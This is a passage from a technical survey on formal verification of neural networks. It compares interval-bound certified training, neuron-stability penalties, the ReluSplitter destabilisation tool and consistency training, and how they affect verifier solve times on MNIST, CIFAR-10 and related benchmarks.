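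In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu (2021) observes that most neurons die (stop responding to inputs) during IBP training, and warns that this could limit what the network can represent. Dead neurons are hard to revive, so current IBP training normally tries to prevent them with a special initialisation that keeps the intervals from growing through the layers, a temporary penalty that controls how many neurons are active, and batch normalisation, which rescales and recentres the values entering each ReLU.

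In *CTBENCH*, a later comparison by an overlapping team, Mao and colleagues measured the share of neurons that are active on unchanged images. After natural training, 43% were active on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10, and certified networks generally had fewer active neurons. But fewer active neurons did not always mean a worse network. On MNIST at radius 0.1, MTL-IBP and TAPS, a method that uses IBP for the early layers and attacks for the rest, deactivated more neurons than plain IBP, yet had higher certified accuracy and higher accuracy on unchanged images. At radius 0.3, where plain IBP lost more accuracy, they kept more neurons active than plain IBP. On CIFAR-10, however, none of the certified methods kept more neurons active at the larger radius.

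### Why looser bounds often train better

Training with IBP, the loosest common bound, often produces the networks with the highest certified accuracy, even though a bound with less slack to remove might seem a better starting point. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained the same small convolutional MNIST network with five relaxations at radius 0.3 and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it.

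| Relaxation | Tightness on a naturally trained network | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% |

The tightness column summarises how many images each relaxation certifies over a range of radii on one fixed, naturally trained network. Higher is better. This is a different measure from propagation tightness. DeepZ gives the same bounds as the linear-programming dual of Kolter and Wong. CROWN keeps the triangle's upper edge and one of its two lower edges, chosen separately for each neuron. hBox uses intervals for unstable ReLUs and exact formulas everywhere else.

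The problem must lie in optimisation, at least when one relaxation is provably tighter than another, as hBox is than IBP. On any given network, hBox certifies every image that IBP does. The best possible network for hBox is therefore at least as good as the best for IBP, but gradient descent fails to find it. Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons for this failure.

Some bounds jump when a parameter changes slightly. Take a network that computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x is an input between −1 and 1 and w is a trainable parameter. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is always 1. The ReLU's input ranges from w − 1 to w + 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by zero if the negative part of this range is at least as long as the positive part, and by x + w otherwise. For w ≤ 0, this gives the correct lower bound of 1. As soon as w is positive, the lower bound on the output becomes w,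 so it drops from 1 to almost 0. The gradient on either side doesn't reflect this drop, and in a large network many neurons can cause one.

Sensitivity measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Under IBP, if the first layer's weights move along a straight line, each output bound is piecewise linear in the distance moved. DeepZ and CROWN multiply by slopes of the form u/(u − l), where the lower limit l and upper limit u both depend on the weights, and each layer compounds these fractions. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, Jovanović and colleagues' formula allows polynomials of degree up to 60,000 in the numerator and denominator. That is a worst case, but such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

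The five relaxations alone are weak evidence for this explanation. Every alternative to IBP has at least one of the two faults, but the number of faults doesn't predict the ranking. CROWN-IBP has both but does better than DeepZ, which has one.

In a more controlled experiment that tests jumps directly, Jovanović and colleagues widened IBP's interval before every ReLU by an amount that varied between 0 and 2 on each side in a sawtooth pattern. They changed the number of jumps while keeping the average widening about the same. With one jump per unit, certified accuracy averaged 78.3% over four runs. It fell to 68.0% with 100 jumps per unit and to 11.3% with 1,000, which is about what guessing would achieve on ten digits. More jumps also mean steeper slopes between them, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of discontinuity, but it shows that a bound of similar width can become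 useless for training.

The same experiments show that looseness itself does not help. Widening the IBP bounds by a constant, which loosens them without adding jumps, only lowered certified accuracy. It was 85.4% with a widening of 0.01 on each side, 80.0% with 1, and 13.4% with 5.

Part of the paradox also comes from measuring tightness before training. IBP is loose on ordinary networks but nearly exact on networks trained with it. Lyu reports that CROWN often gives very loose bounds on IBP-trained networks, although it is provably tighter than IBP if its bounding lines are well chosen. In the one-neuron example at w = 0.5, for instance, IBP gives the correct lower bound of 1, while CROWN's rule gives 0.5.

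The paradox usually holds, but not always. In *CTBENCH*, the CROWN-IBP training method certified somewhat more images than plain IBP at the small radii used for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 kinds of object, although CROWN-IBP also uses IBP to compute its hidden-layer bounds. Mao and colleagues still describe interval bounds as the most effective relaxation for training, despite later attempts to smooth the losses of tighter relaxations.

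### Do certified networks just compute simpler functions?

Certified training usually lowers accuracy. Perhaps the resulting networks are easy to verify only because they compute simpler functions, and their tight bounds are a side effect. If so, any other network that computed the same function would be equally easy to verify.

In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues fed each MNIST network 50 randomly perturbed copies of an image and counted the neurons that switched between active and inactive. The test uses no computed bounds, so loose bounds cannot affect the count. Naturally trained networks had the most switching neurons, and adversarially trained ones had far fewer. Certified networks had fewer still at their training radius. IBP networks had about a third as many as networks trained with EDAC, a newer adversarial method. The certified networks therefore have fewer linear pieces near the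 images, so a verifier has fewer cases to check.

On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, sampling found that 0.97% of the neurons in the IBP-trained network switched, while IBP's own bounds classified 1.26% as unstable. At least three quarters of the neurons classified as unstable therefore do switch, so loose bounds add little to this network's low unstable count.

However, whether neurons switch depends on the network's weights as well as the function it computes. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, but both of its neurons switch at zero, so a verifier may have to split cases even when the network computes a simple function.

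The two toy networks that output 2x₁ and 2x₂ compute the same function, but IBP's bounds are exact on one and twice as wide as necessary on the other. The simplicity of a function therefore can't determine how tight its bounds are. Results from full-sized networks point the same way. On MNIST at radius 0.1, PGD and certified training gave networks with nearly equal accuracy on unchanged and attacked images, but the verifier in *CTBENCH* couldn't prove robustness for any of the first ten images it tried on the PGD network, with 1,000 seconds for each. The similar accuracy rules out much better task performance as the reason the PGD network was harder to verify, but one function may still be simpler than the other, because they can differ within the boxes.

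Experiments with wider networks give further evidence that simplicity is not the whole explanation. Mao and colleagues trained fully connected MNIST networks with six hidden layers on the IBP loss. Widening each layer from 100 to 400 neurons raised certified accuracy from 68% to 80% and accuracy on unchanged images from 86% to 90%, while tightness fell only from 0.87 to 0.80.

In principle, tight bounds need not greatly limit which functions a network can represent. Earlier theoretical work cited by Mao and colleagues proved that ReLU networks certifiable with IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. This result doesn't guarantee that such a network is small or that training will find it, and the accuracy lost in practice suggests that training often doesn't.

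Tightness under IBP explains only part of why these networks are easier to verify. On the SABR-trained CIFAR-10 network in *CTBENCH*, IBP alone certified 12% of images at radius 2/255, while an exact verifier certified 64%. Only 1.4% of the network's neurons switched between active and inactive in sampling, and 2.8% were unstable according to IBP's bounds. The exact verifier therefore had few neurons to split, and it also used tighter bounds than IBP, so it could certify most of the images that IBP could not.

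## Changing neuron stability on purpose

Tjeng and colleagues verified two networks with identical layers, and the one with more unstable neurons took longer. But the networks' weights also differed in other ways, so we can't conclude from this comparison that instability caused the delay. A better test is to change the number of unstable neurons deliberately, and researchers have done this in both directions. Xiao and colleagues lowered the number by adding a penalty to adversarial training. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, raised it by rewriting trained networks without changing the functions they compute.

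### A penalty for unstable neurons

For a neuron with computed limits l and u, the product sign(l) · sign(u) separates stable neurons from unstable ones exactly. Gradient descent can't use this product, because it is constant everywhere except where it jumps. Xiao and colleagues therefore used a smooth substitute, which they added to the loss for every ReLU:

F(l, u) = −tanh(1 + lu)

The penalty is close to 1 when lu is far below zero and approaches −1 as lu becomes large and positive. Its slopes are

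∂F/∂l = −u · s  and  ∂F/∂u = −l · s,  with s = 1 − tanh²(1 + lu).

For an unstable neuron, a gradient step raises l in proportion to u and lowers u in proportion to the size of l, so the limit closer to zero moves faster. With limits of −0.1 and 1, the pull on l is about 0.49 and the pull on u about 0.05, so the neuron moves towards being always active. The pull continues after the neuron becomes stable. With limits of 0.1 and 1, the pull on l is still 0.36, which moves l further above zero and gives the neuron some margin.

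Reducing the slack in the triangle relaxation pushes neurons in the same direction as the penalty does, but the two differ in strength for neurons with wide limits. The factor s is largest at lu = −1 and close to zero when lu is far from −1. With limits of −1 and 7, for example, the penalty's pull on l is only about 0.0002. The penalty therefore acts mainly on neurons that are already fairly close to stable.

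Xiao and colleagues computed the limits with interval arithmetic. For the smaller networks they used a refined version that tracks cancellation through always-active neurons. If x lies between 0 and 1, for example, the neurons ReLU(x + 2) and ReLU(−x + 2) are always active and always sum to 4. Plain interval arithmetic gives [3, 5] for the sum, while the refined version gives exactly 4. The refined version needs more memory, so they trained their larger networks with the plain one.

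The penalty uses bounds on hidden neurons, but the loss contains no bound on the output scores. This makes it a narrower intervention than certified training, which rewards any change that increases the guaranteed margin.

### Solve times with the penalty

Xiao and colleagues trained networks on MNIST using the same layer design with 4,804 ReLUs, and checked them with the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, limited to 120 seconds per image. In one experiment, they trained several networks at radius 0.1, changing only the weight on the penalty. Compared with training without the penalty, one setting reduced the number of unstable neurons by 84%, made verification 65 times faster, and lowered accuracy on unchanged images by 1.00 percentage point.

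Their main comparison used a smaller penalty weight than this on MNIST and a larger one on CIFAR-10. In each pair of values below, the first is for the network without the penalty.

| Dataset and radius | Unstable ReLUs | Mean solve time | Accuracy on unchanged images | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 278 → 101 | 6.43 → 0.49 s | 98.94 → 98.68% | 91.58 → 94.33% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 198 → 108 | 9.41 → 1.13 s | 98.40 → 98.10% | 86.45 → 89.79% |
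| MNIST, 0.3 | 161 → 102 | 11.80 → 2.78 s | 97.75 → 97.33% | 77.99 → 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 360 → 234 | 21.75 → 13.50 s | 64.64 → 61.12% | 45.53 → 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 666 → 54 | 82.91 → 22.33 s | 50.69 → 40.45% | 7.09 → 20.27% |

On MNIST, the penalty made solving 4 to 13 times faster and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The benefit is especially clear at radius 0.1, where the two networks had almost the same accuracy under PGD attack (95.12% and 95.13%), but robustness was much easier to prove for the one trained with the penalty.

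The CIFAR-10 results are weaker. Solving became only 1.6 and 3.7 times faster, while accuracy fell by 3.5 and 10.2 points. At radius 8/255, the share of images proved robust almost tripled, but accuracy under attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. Some of the time saved may come from the second network misclassifying more images, since those need no proof.

All of these speedups leave out the time the verifier spends computing limits and building the mixed-integer program. On MNIST at radius 0.1, these steps took 9.61 seconds without the penalty and 4.98 seconds with it. The mean total fell from about 16 seconds to 5.5, a factor of three instead of thirteen. Across the five settings, the total fell by factors of 1.3 to 3.

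### The larger gain from sparse weights

The networks without the penalty were already much easier to verify than ordinary adversarially trained ones. Xiao and colleagues had made three other changes to them, mostly to increase sparsity, the share of weights equal to zero. They added l1 regularisation, then set every weight smaller than 0.001 to zero. Finally, they replaced ReLUs that rarely switch. A ReLU active on fewer than 10% of the training images became a constant zero, and one inactive on fewer than 10% became a linear unit.

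| MNIST, radius 0.1 | Accuracy on unchanged images | Proved robust | Unstable ReLUs | Mean solve time | Mean build time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s | 651 s |
| With l1 regularisation | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 22.0 s | 79 s |
| And small weights removed | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.7 s | 19 s |
| And rarely switching ReLUs removed | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s | 10 s |

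The first two changes cut the mean solve time from 2,970 to 11.7 seconds and raised the share of proved images from 19% to 89%, while lowering accuracy by 0.18 points. The stability penalty later produced a far smaller gain.

However, the ratio of the two times, about 254, is not a fair measure because the first row covers only the first 100 test images, with a limit of 3,600 seconds each, while the others cover all 10,000 images with a limit of 120 seconds. On the first network, 77 of the 100 queries timed out, and they account for 2,772 seconds of the 2,970-second mean. On the third, 5.8% timed out. If each of those had run for the full hour, the mean would have been about 213 seconds. With equal limits, the ratio would therefore be between 14 and 254, provided the first 100 images are typical. The difference in the percentage of images proved is more reliable evidence, since the network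 with 19% proved was allowed thirty times as long per query.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain to sparsity, which makes the solver's program smaller. But l1 regularisation also cut the number of unstable neurons by two thirds. This is expected, because the l1 term directly shrinks the absolute weights that set the width of the intervals in interval arithmetic, and narrower intervals cross zero less often. The drop from 2,970 to 22 seconds therefore has two causes, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

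Removing the small weights separates the effects of sparsity and neuron stability much better. The number of unstable neurons only fell from 505 to 503, but the mean solve time fell by almost half and the build time by three quarters. Timeouts fell from 13.8% to 5.8%. So sparsity speeds up this verifier even when the number of unstable neurons stays almost the same.

Adversarial training already encourages some sparsity. For a linear model, changing each input by up to ε can shift the output by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so training against the worst change penalises the same sum that l1 regularisation does. Xiao and colleagues also observed many sparse layers in nonlinear networks, but the first row shows that this effect alone was far from enough.

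### Making a stable neuron unstable

Li and Nguyen's tool, ReluSplitter, works in the opposite direction and needs no training. It is based on the identity ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, mentioned above.

In their example, a neuron computes ReLU(z) with z = x₁ + x₂ + 1, where x₁ lies between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. Since z lies in [3, 7], the neuron is always active. ReluSplitter picks a value inside that range, say 4.5, and replaces the neuron with three:

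a = ReLU(z − 4.5),  b = ReLU(4.5 − z),  m = ReLU(a − b + 4.5).

For every input, a − b equals z − 4.5, so m equals ReLU(z). But the input to a now lies in [−1.5, 2.5] and the input to b in [−2.5, 1.5], so both are unstable.

Interval arithmetic loses no precision here. It bounds a to [0, 2.5] and b to [0, 1.5], which gives [3, 7] for the input to m, as before. The triangle relaxation does lose precision. At z = 4.5, a and b are both zero, but the relaxation allows each to be as high as 0.94. The relaxed value of m can therefore be off by 0.94 in either direction, whereas the relaxation of the original neuron was exact.

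One split on the sign of z − 4.5 restores the exact value, because it determines whether each of a and b is active. Li and Nguyen's example network has two other unstable neurons, so they count a rise from 2² = 4 combinations to 2⁴ = 16. Only eight of these can occur, since a and b are never active at once. A verifier that splits on a or b and uses that condition to bound the other would have at most twice as many cases to consider, rather than four times as many.

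In general, the tool also multiplies the two new neurons' weights by random factors, which m cancels out. The outputs of neurons that it leaves alone pass through an extra ReLU that doesn't change them, so the whole layer becomes two layers. In convolutional layers, the tool has to replace an entire filter at once, and it chooses the value that makes as many of the filter's outputs unstable as possible.

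The new network is larger and deeper than the original, which alone could slow a verifier. Li and Nguyen therefore built a control network of the same size by replacing the same neurons with ReLU(pz) + ReLU((1 − p)z), where p is between 0 and 1. This sum also equals ReLU(z), but pz and (1 − p)z both have the same sign as z, so a stable neuron stays stable.

### The slowdown for each verifier

Li and Nguyen tested four verifiers. One was NeuralSAT, which Nguyen helps develop. Another was α,β-CROWN, which won the verification competition in 2025 and 2026 and combines CROWN-style bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. The other two, Marabou and nnenum, ran only on the two sets of fully connected networks because they often time out on convolutional ones.

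The networks came from earlier competitions. ACAS Xu is a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, and MNIST_FC contains fully connected digit classifiers. Oval21 and SRI ResNet contain convolutional and residual classifiers for CIFAR-10. Li and Nguyen kept only queries that the verifiers had solved within one or two minutes. They then changed the first ReLU layer and tripled the time limit. The table gives the time on the changed network divided by the time on the original, so 1 means no change.

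| Networks | Verifier | Same-size control, mean | More unstable neurons, mean | More unstable neurons, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| | Marabou | 1.25 | 2.84 | 1.42 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.13 | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| | nnenum | 1.10 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| MNIST_FC | α,β-CROWN | 1.07 | 12.61 | 1.10 |
| | Marabou | 0.77 | 6.59 | 1.72 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 6.39 | 1.29 |
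| | nnenum | 1.58 | 7.49 | 4.73 |
| Oval21 | α,β-CROWN | 1.12 | 2.99 | 1.87 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 9.83 | 2.63 |
| SRI ResNet | α,β-CROWN | 4.05 | 7.23 | 1.06 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.07 | 4.94 | 1.88 |

The mean is higher with added instability than with added size alone in all twelve rows. The medians are much lower, below 2 in ten rows. Many of the original queries were so easy that loading the network and starting the program took most of the time, and extra unstable neurons hardly affect that time. The queries that were harder to begin with slowed down most.

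Time limits also hide part of the effect. On Oval21 and SRI ResNet, 55 of the changed queries timed out for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. Li and Nguyen reran them with a 20-minute limit, and only seven finished, although every original query had taken under two minutes. On MNIST_FC, the changed networks caused 13 timeouts in 41 queries for Marabou, three for α,β-CROWN, one for nnenum and none for NeuralSAT.

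α,β-CROWN hardly slowed down on ACAS Xu. These networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input box instead of the neurons, which may make the number of unstable neurons matter less.

The control network for SRI ResNet gave less clear results than the others. It slowed α,β-CROWN by a factor of four on average, and some queries timed out on the control even though the verifier solved them on both the original and the destabilised network. One possible reason is that the tool replaces whole filters in this network, and some of a filter's outputs may already be unstable. If z can have either sign, so can pz and (1 − p)z, so the control turns one unstable neuron into two and adds some instability as well as size.

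The verification competition adopted ReluSplitter as a benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set that mixes original and rewritten queries from ACAS Xu, MNIST_FC, Oval21 and a CIFAR-10 benchmark called Biasfield. Ladner and colleagues give the same description for 2026. The scores don't measure slowdown, because the competition awarded no points for speed in either year and the rewritten queries had three times the time limit.

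### Training for stability without computed bounds

The penalty of Xiao and colleagues depends on computed limits, which change with the radius. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs no such limits. It compares the hidden layers' values on a training image and on a perturbed copy, and trains the network to keep its neurons in the same state on both. An attack searches the box for the perturbed copy, as in PGD training, but it looks for the one on which the neurons behave least consistently.

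Counting the neurons that change state would give no useful gradient, so the loss uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. This is an imperfect substitute because a neuron whose input is close to zero can change state without affecting the similarity much. The loss gives smaller layers more weight, and another term keeps the output probabilities on the two images close.

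Liu and colleagues trained MNIST networks at radius 0.3 and ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 test images with a limit of 120 seconds each. They compared their method with the stability penalty, PGD training and TRADES, another adversarial training method, which penalises differences between the outputs on original and perturbed images. These are the results at radius 0.2 for a small network with about 0.17 million parameters and a large one with about 1.9 million. The times exclude queries that ended in a counterexample.

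| Network | Training | Accuracy on unchanged images | Stable neurons | Proved robust | Mean time, proofs and timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | PGD | 98.3% | 66.1% | 71.3% | 33.8 s |
| | TRADES | 99.1% | 27.7% | 85.6% | 21.6 s |
| | Stability penalty | 99.2% | 20.5% | 71.8% | 41.2 s |
| | Consistency | 98.9% | 68.0% | 91.8% | 8.8 s |
| Large | PGD | 99.3% | 10.0% | 0.2% | 119.8 s |
| | TRADES | 99.1% | 17.2% | 2.3% | 117.5 s |
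| | Stability penalty | 99.3% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 118.3 s |
| | Consistency | 99.0% | 68.7% | 46.3% | 71.9 s |

Consistency training made the small network 2.5 to 4.7 times faster to verify than the alternatives, with accuracy at most 0.3 points below the best. On the large network, the verifier almost always timed out without consistency training but finished for nearly half of the images with it.

The stability penalty's poor result should be treated with caution. Liu and colleagues report that only 1.4% of the small network's neurons were stable after training with the penalty at radius 0.3. At the same radius, Xiao and colleagues found about 102 unstable ReLUs in a network with 4,804, so roughly 98% were stable. Xiao and colleagues also used l1 regularisation and pruning, and the two teams computed limits with different verifiers, but the gap is so large that Liu and colleagues' experiment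 probably doesn't show the penalty at its best. Their baselines here also didn't include any certified training method.

Liu and colleagues also combined the method with PGD training. On the large network, this raised the share of images proved robust at radius 0.2 from 0.2% to 83.4% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. On the small network, it lowered accuracy by 5.7 points and reduced the share of images proved robust.

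Comparisons between networks of different accuracy can be misleading, so another test on CIFAR-10, at radius 2/255, compared only networks whose accuracy fell within the same one-point range. These were naturally trained networks fine-tuned with each method. Consistency training still gave the largest share of proved images in every range.

Other methods change the network more directly. Liu and colleagues describe bias shaping, a 2024 method by Xu and colleagues. During training, it adjusts the constants added to unstable neurons' inputs until the neurons become stable. A 2024 method by Baninajjar and colleagues makes a trained network sparser by solving a mixed-integer program, which can be slow for large networks.

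### What remains mixed together

ReluSplitter gives the stronger evidence that instability is a cause. The original and rewritten networks give the same answer on every input, so they have the same accuracy, robustness and margins. The slowdown must therefore come from how the network represents its function, and on the fully connected networks the control rules out size as the main reason.

However, the amount of slowdown doesn't apply to trained networks. ReluSplitter adds unstable neurons to the first layer in pairs that switch at exactly the same inputs. Unstable neurons in an ordinary network usually switch at different inputs, so determining whether one is active may do little to determine whether the others are.

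The penalty acts on realistic networks, but training with it changes the weights and the network's function as well as neuron stability. Xiao and colleagues suspect that their methods compress networks into simpler forms, and they don't report how sparse the weights were with and without the penalty. Some of the 4- to 13-fold speedup could therefore come from sparsity.

The share of stable neurons can also be a poor predictor of verification time. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the small network had more than twice as many stable neurons after PGD training as after TRADES, yet verification took longer and proved fewer images robust. The PGD-trained network was less robust under attack at that radius, so its margins may have been smaller and the proofs harder.

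Building the program for verification can take longer for a larger network, but the search need not be slower if nearly all the neurons are stable. Xiao and colleagues trained a deeper MNIST network with the penalty at radius 0.1 and verified 1,000 images. It had slightly more unstable neurons than the smaller network, 120 compared with 101, but its mean solve time was lower, at 0.27 seconds. Building the program took 157 seconds, compared with 5 for the smaller network.

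A large network can also have a high share of stable neurons and still have too many unstable ones to verify. At radius 0.3, consistency training kept 52.5% of the large network's neurons stable, while the other three methods kept almost none stable. Even so, α,β-CROWN did not prove any image robust on any of the four networks.

To separate these causes, researchers would need queries that let them vary one source of difficulty at a time. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) works towards this by using networks built so that their robustness is known in advance. If a verifier times out on one of them, it has failed to prove something true.

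The interventions support the idea that certified training makes verification easier partly by leaving fewer unstable neurons, which can shorten the search. They don't show how much of the 39-fold difference in Tjeng and colleagues' comparison came from this effect. A direct test would be to rewrite the bound-trained network to have as many unstable neurons as the adversarially trained one, then measure how much of the difference remained.

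## Naturally and adversarially trained networks under newer verifiers

Tjeng and colleagues measured their factor of 39 with a general-purpose mixed-integer solver on eight virtual processors. Researchers have since built verifiers specifically for neural networks, and the leading ones run branch and bound on graphics processors. These verifiers can settle many queries on small adversarially trained networks, but they still almost never finish a proof on large ones. When a large network of the same design is trained with IBP instead, they certify nearly every robust image.

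### How the newer verifiers compute bounds

A mixed-integer solver bounds each case by solving a linear program. α,β-CROWN instead carries linear formulas backwards from the output to the input. This is mostly matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can bound many cases at once. The tool is named after two techniques for tightening these formulas. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) includes the developers' description of it.

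The α technique adjusts the relaxation of each unstable ReLU. The line y = αx lies on or below the ReLU for any α between 0 and 1, so every such α gives a valid bound on the final margin, but some bounds are much tighter than others. The verifier uses gradient ascent to find values of α that tighten the bound.

The β technique uses the splits. Suppose the verifier is minimising a quantity in the branch where a neuron's input x is at least zero. It may subtract βx from that quantity for any β ≥ 0, because doing so never increases the quantity inside the branch. The new minimum over the whole box is therefore still a valid lower bound for the branch. For example, if the quantity is x itself and x lies in [−1, 1], ignoring the split gives a bound of −1. Setting β = 1 makes the quantity zero everywhere and raises the bound to 0, which is exact.

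Splitting matters because relaxing each neuron separately limits how tight the bounds can be. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds a verifier can get by relaxing each ReLU separately without splitting, on normally and robustly trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Even these optimal bounds closed little of the gap between the robustness that faster relaxations could prove and the upper limit on robustness found by PGD attacks.

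The newer verifiers get past this barrier by splitting the problem into cases and by adding constraints that link several neurons. But if the initial bounds are very loose, the verifiers may still need far more splits than the time limit allows.

### PGD and IBP training on a large network

In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues used two adversarial and six certified methods to train the same seven-layer convolutional architecture, which has more than ten million parameters. To certify an image, they first tried IBP and CROWN-IBP bounds. If both failed, they ran MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier that uses multi-neuron constraints, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table compares both adversarial methods with plain IBP training.

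| Dataset and radius | Training | Accuracy on unchanged images | Attacked accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGD | 99.47% | 98.97% | 0 of 10 images |
| | EDAC | 99.58% | 98.95% | 0 of 10 images |
| | IBP | 98.87% | 98.27% | 98.26% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 99.43% | 93.83% | 0 of 10 images |
| | EDAC | 99.51% | 95.02% | 0 of 10 images |
| | IBP | 98.54% | 94.30% | 93.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | 0 of 10 images |
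| | EDAC | 89.18% | 72.42% | 0 of 10 images |
| | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | 0 of 10 images |
| | EDAC | 78.95% | 42.48% | 0 of 10 images |
| | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 46.78% | 33.16% | 0 of 10 images |
| | EDAC | 46.79% | 33.16% | 0 of 10 images |
| | IBP | 26.77% | 19.84% | 19.82% |

On MNIST at radius 0.1, the PGD-trained network withstands attacks slightly better than the IBP-trained one, but the verifier proved nothing about it, reaching the 1,000-second limit on each of the ten images tried. Certifying all 10,000 test images on the IBP-trained network took about 2,500 seconds, or a quarter of a second per image. If those ten images are typical, verification takes at least 4,000 times as long per image on the PGD-trained network.

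This factor isn't directly comparable with the earlier 39, because the network is much larger and the quick checks run first. But it is no evidence that faster verifiers have closed the gap.

The training settings don't explain the failure either. For MNIST at radius 0.1, Mao and colleagues trained every network at radius 0.2, so the PGD-trained network had some margin. They also used five times as much l1 regularisation for it as for the IBP-trained network. Xiao and colleagues had found that l1 regularisation can make an adversarially trained network much faster to verify, but it was not enough at this strength and network size.

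Ten images are too few to justify a figure as precise as the "≈ 0" that *CTBENCH* lists as certified accuracy. If a quarter of all test images were provable within the time limit, there would still be a 6% chance of finding none among ten. The sample does rule out anything close to 98%.

The ten-image sample is even less informative on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the PGD-trained network classifies only about 36% of images correctly under attack, so even a perfect verifier would be expected to certify at most three or four of the ten. The ten adversarially trained networks together provide stronger evidence, since none of the 100 queries produced a proof, but the queries are not independent because networks for the same dataset were tested on the same ten images. Running all 10,000 images to the time limit would take 116 days per network on one machine.

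All of these failures also come from a single verifier, MN-BaB. Mao and colleagues compared it with a second branch-and-bound tool, OVAL, on CIFAR-10 networks from certified training. The tools gave different results for only 15 of 10,000 images at radius 2/255 and 9 at 8/255. Mao and colleagues did not compare the tools on the adversarially trained networks.

On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the IBP-trained network is 21 percentage points less accurate than the PGD-trained network on unchanged images and 16 points less accurate under attack. However, its true robust accuracy is known to lie between 55.99% and 56.10%, while the PGD-trained network's is known only to be at most 72.41%. Newer certified methods such as MTL-IBP recover some of the lost accuracy but leave more images undecided.

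### Smaller adversarially trained networks

Experiments with α,β-CROWN suggest that its success depends heavily on network size. In the tests by Liu and colleagues described earlier, the verifier proved most images robust on a small PGD-trained MNIST network but almost none on one with about eleven times as many parameters.

The safeNLP benchmark from the 2024 competition contains two more such networks, both text classifiers with 30 inputs and 128 ReLUs, trained with a form of PGD. Brix and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 queries within the 20-second limit for each, proving 421 and finding counterexamples for the other 659.

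The other benchmark has two small vision transformers, image classifiers that use attention layers, with about 70,000 parameters each. Both were trained mainly with PGD, and one also used a weak IBP term. The benchmark excludes queries that a strong PGD attack could break or that a quickly computed bound could prove. Of the 200 that remained, α,β-CROWN proved 84 within 100 seconds each and left 116 undecided. Adversarial training therefore doesn't always make a network too hard to verify.

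### Bounds before any search

Computing bounds in a single pass shows how much work is left for branch and bound. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) did this for six-layer convolutional networks in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*. They developed CORA, a verification toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, and wanted networks that it could verify without branch and bound.

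Their check encloses the possible values at each layer in a zonotope. A zonotope is the set of all points formed by adding fixed vectors to a centre, with each vector multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Multiplying the centre and the vectors by a weight matrix computes weighted sums exactly, so positive and negative effects of the same input can cancel, which interval arithmetic does not allow.

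Unstable ReLUs still add error. If a ReLU's input x has limits of −1 and 1, for example, the method approximates the ReLU by x/2. The true output exceeds x/2 by 0 to 0.5, so the method encloses it as x/2 + 0.25, plus or minus 0.25. The "plus or minus 0.25" adds a new vector to the zonotope.

Set-based training uses these enclosures in its loss:

(1 − τ) × loss at the centre of the output zonotope + (τ/ε) × size of the output zonotope

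A larger τ puts more weight on small output sets. Koller and colleagues compared this method with IBP and the adversarial method TRADES on datasets including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Each pair of values below gives accuracy under a PGD attack, then the share of images that one zonotope pass proved robust.

| Dataset and radius | TRADES | IBP | Set-based |
|---|---|---|---|
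| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.40%, 0.00% | 96.32%, 95.58% | 97.52%, 95.89% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 78.34%, 0.00% | 61.27%, 46.93% | 72.35%, 39.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.35%, 0.00% | 42.13%, 36.83% | 55.17%, 37.79% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.80%, 0.00% | 8.76%, 2.89% | 14.80%, 0.02% |

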